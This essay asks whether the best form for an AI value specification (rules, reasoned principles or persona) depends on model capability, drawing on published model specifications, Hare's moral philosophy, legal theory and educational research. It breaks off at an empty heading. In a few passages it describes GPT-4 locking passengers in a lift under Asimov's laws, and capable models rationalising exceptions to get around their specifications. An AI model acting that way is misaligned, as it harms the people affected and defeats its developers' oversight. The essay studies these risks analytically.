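# Does the best way to specify values to an AI model depend on how capable the model is?

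## Three ways to specify values, and what it means for the best one to depend on capability

A value specification is any text or training data that tells an artificial intelligence (AI) model how it should behave and what it should care about. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write specifications for them, some of which run to thousands of words. A specification can list rules, set out principles and the reasons for them, or describe who the model is and let its behavior follow from that. Developers disagree about which form works best, and the answer may depend on how capable the model is.

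### One norm in three forms

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers all owe their clients confidentiality. Suppose a developer wants a model that works as an adviser to respect the same duty. As a rule, it might read:

> Never tell a third party anything a client has told you, unless the client has agreed in writing.

A rule list consists of sentences like this one, which state required and forbidden behaviour and give no reasons. The developer could instead write a reasoned principle, which states a general value and explains why it holds:

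> Keep what clients tell you private. People get good advice only if they describe their situation fully, and they will hold back if you might repeat what they say. Privacy matters less when it would leave someone in serious danger.

Or the developer could use an identity framing, a description of the model's character, role or persona:

> You are an adviser of the old school. Families have brought you their troubles for thirty years, and they come back because you are discreet.

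The last version contains no instruction about confidentiality at all. The model has to infer one from the kind of person in the description.

On easy cases the three texts lead to the same behaviour. If a client's brother asks what the client plans to do with the family firm, a model following any of them should decline to answer. The texts differ when the brother asks only whether the client came in on Thursday. The wording of the rule doesn't cover this, since the client never told the adviser about the visit, but the reason given with the principle does, because clients will hold back if their visits become known. A model given only an identity has to work out what a discreet adviser would do. If the client mentions a plan to hurt the brother, the rule forbids a warning. The principle allows one, but the model must judge whether the danger is serious enough. With only an identity, the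 model must also judge whether a discreet adviser would ever give a warning.

Published specifications mix the forms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It still includes a few absolute prohibitions and aims to explain the rules it imposes, and a good part of it discusses what kind of entity Claude is. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contains hard rules that no user can override, adjustable defaults, rubrics for grey areas and short worked examples, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*.

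*Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), an essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, sorts approaches under three similar headings: principles, policies and personality. However, it uses "principles" to mean a handful of axioms from which right conduct should follow, such as Kant's categorical imperative, rather than everyday values with reasons attached. The essay also mentions a change to the Model Spec, relevant to the confidentiality example, under which a model should not lie even to protect a confidence. Any of the three forms can rank one norm over another in this way. Two companies' documents may therefore differ in content as well as form, so comparing the models they produce cannot isolate the effect of form. An experiment to isolate it has to keep the norm fixed and vary only the form in which it is stated.

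### How a specification reaches a model

A language model is a mathematical function that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompting doesn't change the parameters. The developer adds the specification to the text that the model receives with the user's message, and it influences the model's answers only while it is included. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the parameters, so the behaviour can persist when the specification is no longer included.

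*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual training sequence as pretraining on a massive and diverse body of text, followed by post-training on a far smaller and usually narrower set. Some developers add midtraining, an intermediate phase on specialised material mixed with general text. Developers can use a specification at several of these points. In midtraining, they can include documents about the desired values. In post-training, they can train the model to imitate answers that comply with the specification (supervised fine-tuning). They can also score the model's own answers for compliance and adjust its parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning). Anthropic uses its constitution in both post-training methods, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026).

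The example answers and the scores often come from another model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to construct conversations, write responses that follow it and rank possible answers, and that the company can train later versions of Claude on the results. In such a process, the specification reaches two models in different ways. The reader is the model that interprets the written text, and the learner is the model that trains on the data or scores the reader produces.

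The distinction between the model that reads a specification and the model that acts on it hardly matters with a prompt, because one model does both. It matters a great deal in training, where the two can differ. For example, a large model might read the confidentiality principle and write ten thousand sample conversations, which a developer then uses to train a small model. The small model never sees the principle. It has to learn a pattern from conversations in which the large model has already decided when silence becomes dangerous, rather than work that out from first principles. If the small model writes the conversations and the large model is trained on them, the small model may misjudge the hard cases, and the large model may then learn those misjudgments very well.

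The claim that capable models do better with reasons is therefore two claims. The first is that a capable model applies reasons more accurately when it reads them. The second is that a capable model generalises better from training material produced using those reasons. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In an intermediate case, developers train a model directly on the specification document, so the model sees the text but learns to predict it rather than receiving it as an instruction.

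### Measuring capability

Capability here means how well a model performs on demanding tasks in general. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from the model's number of parameters, its generation, or its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These measures usually agree, but when they don't, a study's conclusion about "stronger models" may depend on which measure the researchers chose.

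Parameter count is the oldest of the three and the most convenient for an experiment. Across 579 models, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and general ability, which leaves most of the variation among models unexplained. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and only gradually beyond 30 billion. The relation also changes over time. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that the number of parameters open models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 3.3 months.

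That trend has a limit. Better training fits reasoning and instruction-following into fewer parameters, but storing a fact such as the founding year of a minor institution takes capacity however good the training is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts and found no detectable improvement over time in recall at a given size, among 100 open models with known release dates. A new small model can therefore reason better than an old large one and still know less. The parameter count can also be ambiguous, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and so have both a total count and a smaller active count. In Li's data, the total count predicted knowledge better. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish these figures, so the distinction is mostly of no practical use for those models.

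Generation, or release date, is public for nearly every model and tracks capability closely. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models. But developers release small models alongside large ones in each generation. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a budget model from 2024, scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 1.60. GPT-5 scores 2.65.

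Ho and colleagues derived that scale from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a measure of how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ the function that squeezes the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because every benchmark sits on the same scale, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. It treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

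The simplification of treating capability as a single quantity holds up fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks. That factor also tracked release date. The leaderboard lists many models several times, at different reasoning-effort settings, so a model's score can change even when its parameters don't. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, scores also depend on the surrounding software. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, the program that turns its text into actions, because the same model can score quite differently in different scaffolds.

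For the question of form, the cleanest comparison is usually between models of several sizes from one family, since they tend to share training data and methods. Models from different generations differ in data, methods and often size, so if the newer one responds better to reasons, any of these could be the cause. Some differences between models may have little to do with capability. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) applied one method of training on specification documents to six models, and the effects varied a lot between them.

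### Main effects, interactions and crossovers

Imagine an experiment in which a weak model and a strong model each receive the confidentiality norm twice, once as rules and once with reasons, and the experimenter counts how often they break a confidence. Let Y be the violation rate, C the model's capability and F the form, with F = 0 for rules and F = 1 for reasons. The simplest equation in which the effect of form can depend on capability is

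Y = a + bC + cF + dCF.

Here a is the violation rate of a model at C = 0 under rules, and b is the change in that rate with each unit of capability. Switching from rules to reasons changes the violation rate by c + dC, so c is the effect of the switch at C = 0, and d is how much that effect changes with each unit of capability. Form and capability interact if d is not zero. If d is zero, reasons help or hurt every model by the same amount, and a graph of violations against capability shows two parallel lines.

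The following figures are invented, with the weak model at C = 0 and the strong one at C = 1.

| | Rules | Reasons | Effect of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Strong model | 10% | 4% | −6 points |
| Average of the two | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

The bottom row gives the main effect of form, which is its effect averaged over the models. Reasons produce 2 points more violations on average, so rules look slightly better. The interaction, d, is the difference between the two effects above that row, −6 − 10 = −16 points. A developer who looked only at the average would give the strong model rules and get a violation rate of 10%, when reasons would have given 4%.

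Putting the numbers into the equation gives an effect of 10 − 16C, which is zero at C = 0.625. Rules work better below that point and reasons work better above it. If the effect changes smoothly with capability, the data imply a crossing somewhere between the two models. Its position is much less certain because it depends on the assumption of straight lines and on how capability is measured. If the weak model has 1 billion parameters and the strong one has 100 billion, the lines cross at about 63 billion when C rises in proportion to the parameter count, but at about 18 billion when C rises with its logarithm, as researchers often assume. Finding out which scale is right would require results from more than two models. Comparing all three forms requires a second F term and a second interaction, and each pair of forms may have its own crossing.

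*Quint* (Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of interaction in medical and psychological treatment. In a qualitative, or crossover, interaction, treatment A is better for some patients and treatment B for others. In a quantitative interaction, the same treatment is better for everybody by varying margins, so only a crossover gives a clinician grounds for treating the groups differently.

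The same goes for specifications. Take a second invented case, in which reasons cut violations from 30% to 24% in the weak model and from 10% to 8% in the strong one. The benefit shrinks from 6 points to 2, which is an interaction of 4 points, but the developer should use reasons both times. "The best form depends on capability" means that a crossover exists. The size of the benefit affects the choice only when one form costs more or takes more work than the other. Reasons make prompts longer and may take more work to write and test, so a developer could decide that they are worth using for a 6-point benefit but not for a 2-point one.

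Crossovers are also better evidence because they do not depend on the measure the experimenter chooses. In the second invented case, reasons remove a fifth of the violations in both models, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. For yes-or-no outcomes, White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, observe that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but never a qualitative one (a crossover).

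Changing the measure can even reverse which group seems to benefit more. *Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) simulates a company whose mentoring programme lowers the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The programme helps on-site workers far more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but it helps remote workers far more in relative terms, cutting their risk of quitting by 76% against 30%. Comparisons of weak and strong models can mislead in the same way, because a strong model that seldom breaks a confidence has few percentage points left to gain. Interactions also generally take more data to detect than main effects. A reversal like the one in the table, with 30% against 40% in one model and 10% against 4% in the other, remains a reversal whether it is measured in percentage points, ratios or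 odds.

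## Arguments for and against matching the form to capability

The best way to specify values changes from rules to reasons as models become more capable only if rules work better for weak models and reasons work better for strong ones. An argument that explains only why rules work better for weak models implies at most that the advantage of rules shrinks as models improve. Several arguments from developers and philosophers support only one of the two conditions. Some depend more on a model's values, or on the stakes, than on its capability.

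### Rules as a substitute for inference

A model applying a general principle must notice that the principle bears on the case, predict what each possible answer would lead to, and weigh the results. A weak model can go wrong at any of these steps. A rule removes most of them because whoever wrote it has already done that work. For example, to follow "Never tell a third party anything a client has told you", a model has to do little more than recognise a third party and something a client said.

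OpenAI gives this as one reason for the amount of detail in its Model Spec. It writes that some policies compensate for "insufficient intelligence" in models that might not reliably derive the right behaviour from higher-level principles, although this is becoming less true over time. Its example is an instruction telling earlier models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. Language models produce text in order, so a model that starts with the answer has to get it right before writing any of the steps. Current models show their work anyway, because they learned to do so in reinforcement learning.

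The example doesn't carry over easily to values. Showing work is a technique for getting calculations right, and calculations have correct answers that training can reward. OpenAI says that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in fields with objective criteria of success, such as mathematics, but it doesn't name any ethical rule that its models no longer need. Training also produced the behaviour directly, which made the instruction redundant, so the models didn't replace a rule with a reason. A newer generation of models may need fewer rules because it is more intelligent or because its developers trained the behaviour in, and both usually happen at once.

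Some of OpenAI's policies make up for missing context, which a more capable model would lack too. An assistant sees the current conversation but rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or which safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI argues that even where a model could reach the right answer with enough research and thought, a specific policy saves that effort and makes answers to similar prompts more consistent. So rules keep some of their value for strong models. They might help weak models more, because those models are worse at inferring what to do, but that doesn't explain why a strong model would do better without rules.

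### Archangels and proles

The philosopher R. M. Hare linked the use of moral rules to the abilities of the person using them. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, described two imaginary extremes, which he developed further in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He sees all the features of a new situation at once, including the consequences of each action, and settles on a prescription he could accept in anyone's position. He doesn't need general principles. The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *1984*, can't reason critically even when he has time. He needs simple principles, which he has to learn from other people through education or imitation.

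Everyone resembles both characters to some degree, Hare says, so whether to reason a case out or fall back on a principle depends on one's "powers of thought and character". He argues that people need simple principles because they can't learn very complicated ones, often have to act quickly and under stress, and meet new situations that resemble old ones only in their main features. A person without settled habits would be like a driver who had to decide afresh at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. People also deceive themselves. Someone in trouble easily concludes that a lie would do a lot of good and little harm to anyone else, which Hare calls "cooking" the reasoning.

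The limits on learning and time matter less for a language model, which can take in far longer instructions than a person can memorise and work through a hard case in minutes. But intelligence alone doesn't prevent self-deception. Hare warns that people who misjudge themselves when they play the archangel may end up as fallen archangels. Of the archangel's qualities, capability benchmarks measure only his powers of thought. On Hare's view, we should therefore expect a crossover only if models become more trustworthy as they become more capable.

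Hare also argues that someone capable of critical thinking has to select the prole's principles, and that the best set is the one whose acceptance leads to actions closest to the archangel's. Unusual cases count only in proportion to their frequency. If seat belts reduce injuries in 95% of severe collisions and increase them in 5%, drivers should wear them, and describing one of the exceptions doesn't change that. For AI models, this suggests that a strong model could work out which simple rules produce the best results and a weak one could learn them.

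However, the simple principles of Hare's prole are closer to a trained character than to a list of rules, even though they can be stated in short sentences. A well brought up person feels guilty about breaking one even when breaking it is right, and Hare thinks this is good. He rejects the name "rules of thumb" because an engineer can drop a rule of thumb without feeling guilty.

In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) argues that simple rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that people often have no ready-made rule to apply, so they need critical thinking very frequently. If that's right, simple principles may not suit weak reasoners, because a model that can't think critically would struggle with a list of rules too. It would handle ordinary questions about confidentiality but fail when a client threatens someone, because a rule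 about preventing harm would contradict the rule about confidentiality. Developers can reduce the problem by ranking the rules, as OpenAI does when it gives each policy in the Model Spec a level of authority, but ranking settles only conflicts that somebody foresaw or that involve rules at different levels.

### When judgment should give way to rules

Anthropic's constitution states most clearly the other half of the crossover, the claim that strong models do better with judgment. Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make the model harder to manipulate. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Good judgment can adapt to new cases, though it is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

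Askell and Carlsmith give two reasons for generally preferring judgment. One, a direct appeal to capability, is that Claude is "highly capable", so Anthropic can treat it like an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment rather than follow rigid checklists. The comparison supports this argument less than it seems to, because senior professionals have earned trust over years of work that others could observe, and they answer for their mistakes. Some also still have to use checklists, as airline captains with thousands of flying hours do.

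The other reason is that, in Askell and Carlsmith's view, training a model to use judgment along with a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than training it on unexplained constraints, because even narrow training can change a model's broader picture of what it is. If developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations.

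That argument doesn't involve capability. If unexplained rules have this effect on every model, giving reasons is better at every level of capability. Capability could still matter if strong models draw broader conclusions from narrow training than weak ones do, but the constitution doesn't include this claim. Experiments can test it by training models on the same rules with and without their reasons.

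The constitution also lists three conditions under which clear rules make the most sense: when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Only the second concerns the model's own abilities, and even that one does so only partly.

Take severity first. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 5% of cases, at a cost of 1 each time, so that it costs 0.05 per case on average. Judgment fails with probability p, at a cost of L. Judgment is then the better choice if

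pL < 0.05.

Suppose a rule has an expected loss of 0.05 per case, and each failure of judgment causes a loss of L. When L is 2, a weak model that fails 10% of the time should have the rule, because its judgment has an expected loss of 0.2 per case. A strong model that fails 1% of the time should use judgment, because its expected loss is only 0.02. When L is a million, judgment is better only if the model fails less than once in 20 million cases, so both models should have the rule. The developer couldn't confirm such a low failure rate anyway, because being 95% confident of it would take about 60 million test cases without a failure. These figures are invented, but they show that capability can change which approach is better at moderate stakes and still make no practical difference at extreme ones.

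A fixed rule can remove the incentive to manipulate whoever follows it. Fraudsters have no reason to call a bank whose clerks never release money over the telephone. If the bank lets its clerks decide, fraudsters will keep calling, and cleverer clerks will stop more of them but won't make the attempts pointless. Similarly, a capable model may be harder to fool than a weak one, but anyone can try many times with little effort.

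Robust judgment depends partly on capability, because more capable models are less likely to misunderstand a situation or overlook a consequence. But judgment can also fail because a model's values are wrong. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to put support for human oversight above its broader ethics because training is imperfect, and a model might have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. They want Claude to keep to this priority even when it is confident in its reasoning. A higher benchmark score doesn't rule out bad values, and a more capable model with bad values is more dangerous.

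### What intelligence leaves open

OpenAI considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model could infer everything from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It replies that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values. For example, better reasoning wouldn't settle whether an adviser should break a confidence to prevent a modest financial loss, because somebody has to decide how much privacy matters.

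*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with judges, who apply rules and earlier decisions to cases that nobody foresaw. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who named two handicaps in writing rules for the future, a "relative ignorance of fact" and a "relative indeterminacy of aim". Legislators don't know what cases will arise, and they haven't decided what they would want in all of them. A capable model can help with the first handicap because it sees the facts of the case when it answers. But it can't discover an aim that its developers never settled, and can at most predict what they would have decided.

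OpenAI adds that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable, more autonomous and more widely deployed, so a clear framework becomes more important. Greater capability alone should reduce the harm, because a more capable model misreads its principles less often, but autonomy and scale increase it. A chatbot that misreads a principle writes a bad paragraph, while an agent may act on the misreading before anyone notices, perhaps in thousands of conversations at once. The total harm depends on how often a model misreads, how many cases it handles and how much harm each error does. Developers tend to give more independence to the models they consider most capable, so all three factors change together, and the total harm could rise or fall.

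Ambiguity remains a practical problem even in specifications that look like rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the lift. Told later that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good. Although Asimov's laws are ranked and absolute, the model still had to judge for itself which choice would do more harm.

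He and colleagues also measured disagreement by asking five open models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in over 85%. Unanimity is a demanding test, since five judges who each independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time would disagree in about half of all cases. Still, many of these rules are so general that a developer who used a different model to score responses would be training towards a somewhat different standard.

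The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly or according to their purpose, without changing the rules' wording. Disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules when the models had no such guidance, although some kinds of guidance helped with one rule and not another. Developers can therefore reduce ambiguity without adding rules, and a statement of purpose may work as well as a list of exceptions. OpenAI's argument supports clear specifications that rank values openly, and reasoned principles can do this too. Because the five models were broadly similar in capability, the study can't show whether stronger models agree more.

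In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI also argues for keeping rules because people can debate them, decide on them and then all follow them, including those who disagree. He thinks this is one of the most important benefits of rules and that Anthropic's list of benefits leaves it out. OpenAI's Model Spec has a process for changes and a public log of them. Barak suggests that OpenAI might remove some rules as models get smarter and add others as situations become more complex. Human laws have multiplied over time, and he wouldn't replace them with trust in everyone's best efforts even if everyone were intelligent and well-meaning. He wants models to use moral intuition as a judge does, to interpret the rules in cases nobody foresaw.

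This case for rules rests on what people need from a specification, which doesn't change with the model's ability to read it. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for humans, whereas Askell and Carlsmith write primarily for Claude. A developer could publish rules for the public and train the model on something else, as long as the model's behaviour matched the rules. OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything. As systems become more autonomous, it expects reliability to depend increasingly on broader skills and dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding unpleasant surprises. When Barak tried ChatGPT and Claude, he found their answers more similar than different, so the models may differ less than the documents suggest.

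### Clever readings

A stronger model might also use its intelligence to get around a specification. Principles with exceptions seem the easiest to get around. For example, the reasoned version of the confidentiality norm makes an exception for serious danger. A user can invent a danger to get a client's secrets, and a model can wrongly conclude that one exists because disclosure would help it finish a task.

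*Richard Mervyn Hare*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes Hare's distinction between a principle's observance utility, the good that would come of people acting on it, and its acceptance utility, roughly the good that would come of people intending to act on it. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly. It might do less good among people skilled at false rationalisation, because those who wanted to commit adultery would convince themselves that their marriages were breaking up. Specific exceptions therefore tend to raise observance utility and lower acceptance utility. If capability improves a model's skill at rationalisation more than its honesty, the gap between the two utilities grows and firm rules become more valuable for stronger models, which is the opposite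 of what the argument from weak inference predicts.

Explaining the reason for a rule could make an agent less likely to follow it. Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie objected to Hare that an agent can't treat a principle as binding while remembering that it is only a device for getting good results. An agent that knows the justification can ask whether it holds today. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim and the principles of warfare at once. According to the encyclopedia entry, this answer is convincing for ordinary rules of thumb but much less so for principles that are supposed to withstand temptation.

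Askell and Carlsmith explain Anthropic's absolute prohibitions and hope that Claude will agree with the explanations, but they want Claude to comply even if it has somehow become convinced that ethics requires otherwise. The reasons are meant to help the model understand the rules and perhaps to help it generalise. A developer can therefore give a model reasons for a rule without letting it decide whether to comply, an option people overlook when they treat "rules or reasons" as a single choice.

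Rules also have loopholes. A model could obey the letter of the confidentiality rule and still reveal a client's plans by reporting what it had inferred from the client's documents rather than anything the client had told it. OpenAI tries to prevent this by instructing its models to follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter. But a model has to know an instruction's purpose to follow its spirit, so it still needs the reasons behind the rules.

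The intelligence that helps a model construct a bad argument also helps it recognise one, especially when the argument comes from a user. Theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger. That depends on whether the model tends to look for ways around the values it was given, which again depends on its values.

### Characters a model has to know

An identity framing such as "an adviser of the old school" can work only as well as the model understands that type of person. Askell and Carlsmith rely on similar knowledge when they use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". They expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because so much of its training consists of human text. The persona selection hypothesis, which holds that training selects one of the characters a model has already learned, rests on the same assumption.

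If this is right, identity framings should work better in models that represent people in more detail. The capability that matters may be knowledge more than reasoning. Li found that recall of obscure facts depends on a model's size, and the same could be true of knowledge about obscure kinds of people. A new small model might then be better than an old large one at applying reasons but worse at playing a country solicitor.

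Doctors, teachers and kindly grandmothers appear so often in training text that even small models may have learned enough about them, so a stronger model would have an advantage only with unusual characters. Hare's prole can pick up his principles by copying people, and a weak model may likewise copy a familiar type more reliably than it applies an explained principle. Identity would then be the best form for weak models. Detailed knowledge of a character can even be a drawback, since a model that has learned a lot about old-school advisers has also learned that some of them kept quiet about their clients' frauds.

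### What it costs to write and apply a rule

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules generally take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the subject in advance, while standards take more work to use, because each driver and each court has to figure out what they require.

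The better form therefore depends on how often similar cases recur. Let a rule cost R to write and r to apply in each case, and a standard S and s. Over n cases the rule is cheaper if

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r).

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 more units of effort to write than a standard and saves 5 units each time somebody applies it. It breaks even after 200 cases. A more capable reader interprets standards more easily, so the saving might fall to 0.5 units, and the rule would then need 2,000 cases to break even. For a company whose models hold millions of conversations, common questions would still come up often enough to justify rules, but some rarer ones would not. In Kaplow's framework, capability therefore moves the boundary between rules and standards without making either best overall, and how often a case comes up may matter more.

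Kaplow also considers whether people will find out what the law requires. When a rule is easy to learn, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard that a court will interpret later. A model given a rule in its prompt has to do almost nothing to learn it. Given a standard, it has to predict how its developers would judge its answer, which a weak model does badly. Kaplow's analysis is consistent with the argument from weak inference.

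He separates timing from complexity, however, so a rule needn't be simple. Many complaints that rules cover too much or too little are complaints about short rules, and a capable model can follow a rule with forty exceptions. Greater capability might therefore favour longer rules over general principles. Some legal scholars expect AI to have this effect on the law. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicts that AI will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary by producing "micro-directives", instructions specific enough to fit each situation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (Fagan and Levmore, 2019) describes a general expectation that AI will move law from standards towards rules, but argues that machine learning is less impressive when the future doesn't resemble the past.

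The legal scholars and Anthropic seem to disagree about whether AI favors rules because the scholars are discussing the capability of the rule-writer and Anthropic that of the reader. A more capable writer can foresee more cases, which improves the rules, while a more capable reader can handle cases nobody foresaw, which makes rules less necessary. Both effects are present when one model drafts the specification and another follows it. The legal comparison is also limited because a standard can state a general duty without giving a reason for it, so evidence that a reader can handle general wording is not yet evidence that explanations help.

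### Four rival predictions

The arguments about rules and reasons lead to four incompatible predictions about how often models will violate a fixed norm. Identity framings would need separate comparisons. An experiment has to vary the stakes as well as the model. If it used only low-stakes cases, reasons could outperform rules at every capability level either because reasons are always better or because errors in those cases do little harm. Comparing deployed models doesn't solve this problem, since developers tend to give their strongest models the most serious work.

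| Prediction | What happens when reasons replace rules | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fade in value with capability | Weak models violate the norm more often; strong models do so less often, or about as often | Strong models can work out what a rule would have told them |
| One form wins at every level | Violations change in the same direction in weak and strong models | Unexplained rules generalise badly whatever the model |
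| Stronger models need firmer rules | Reasons compare worse with rules as capability rises | Clever readers find ways around loose wording, and autonomous ones do more damage when they misread it |
| Stakes decide, and capability doesn't | Reasons do better where errors are cheap and worse where they are severe, in weak and strong models alike | No realistic gain in accuracy makes up for a catastrophic error |

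## Research on matching instruction to ability, and why its findings often failed to replicate

Educational psychologists have looked for crossovers in people since the 1950s. They use the term aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI) for the idea that the best instruction for a person depends on a trait such as ability. They have tested this kind of claim for far longer than AI researchers have, and they learned a good deal about how such findings go wrong, although results from students can't show how language models behave.

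### Cronbach's proposal

Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist known for his work on testing, called for this research in his 1957 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. He complained that psychology had split in two. Experimenters compared treatments, such as two ways of teaching, and regarded differences between people as noise. Correlational psychologists studied those differences and regarded variation in treatment as noise. In schools and workplaces, experimenters looked for the one method with the highest average result, while correlational psychologists took the existing system for granted and picked the people likely to succeed in it. Neither group could find out whether different people needed different methods.

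Cronbach suggested drawing a line for each treatment to show how results rise with aptitude. Unless the lines cross, everyone should get the same treatment, so an aptitude test doesn't help choose a treatment, even if it predicts results very well.

Cronbach's example came from Vienna, where Wolfgang Böhm showed some children a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo and had matched groups read the text of the soundtrack. The two groups understood the story about equally well on average, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with understanding the film and only 0.30 with understanding the text. If both groups had the same average and spread of scores, a child one standard deviation above average in ability would do 0.47 standard deviations better with the film than with the text, and a child one standard deviation below average would do that much better with the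 text. Nobody could explain this, and Cronbach said that such findings still had to be replicated.

He also doubted that general intelligence was the right trait to use. A general test predicts success in every subject, so it tends not to show which of two subjects or methods suits a student better. The same could be true of capability in language models. A model with a high overall score will probably both follow rules and apply reasons better than a weak model, so the score alone doesn't show whether a developer should write rules or reasons.

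### What the search found

Cronbach and his Stanford colleague Richard Snow studied the question for about ten years and published a long review, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*, in 1977. They defined aptitude as any characteristic that forecasts a person's success under a given treatment, including anxiety and motivation as well as ability. While the book was in press, Snow (1976) summarised their conclusion in *Research on Aptitudes*: interactions clearly existed, and some were replicable, but few were well understood and none was ready for classroom use.

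Cronbach later judged the research more harshly. His former student Shavelson quotes him in the memoir *Lee J. Cronbach* (2009) as saying that "almost no ATI effects were confirmed by multiple studies". For example, a test of spatial ability sometimes predicted how much students learned from lessons full of diagrams and sometimes didn't. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* (2022) describes the 1977 book as "full of null results".

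The strongest interactions involved general ability, despite Cronbach's earlier doubts. According to Shavelson, students of above-average ability gained from teaching that left them to organise and interpret much of the material, while those of below-average ability gained from highly structured teaching. This is the finding in the review closest to the claim that weak models need rules and strong ones can work from principles.

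Some findings about personality looked solid at first. George Domino had one instructor teach four sections of an introductory psychology course, two in a structured style that rewarded conformity and two in a style that encouraged independence. Students did better in the sections that matched how they liked to achieve, whether independently or by conforming. Domino compared only students at the extremes, which makes an interaction easier to find but gives no information about the many students in between. Dowaliby and Schumer found that anxious students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, and relaxed students learned more when they took part. Domino replicated that result in an English course.

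It wasn't clear, though, whether these studies had compared the same thing, because a structured course can include a lot of student participation or hardly any, and so can an unstructured one. In 1976 Penelope Peterson varied structure and participation separately. One teacher taught a two-week unit to four high school classes, 94 students in all, with a different combination of high or low structure and high or low participation in each. According to Snow, the interactions roughly matched Domino's results, but they complicated the finding about anxiety and showed that the general explanation he and Cronbach had proposed was too simple. Because Peterson had only one class for each combination, anything peculiar to a class could look like an effect of the teaching.

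A rule list is also usually more specific than a set of reasoned principles, and often shorter and more forceful. An experiment that compares the two as developers normally write them may therefore find an interaction between the model's capability and any of these features.

### Interactions that depend on other interactions

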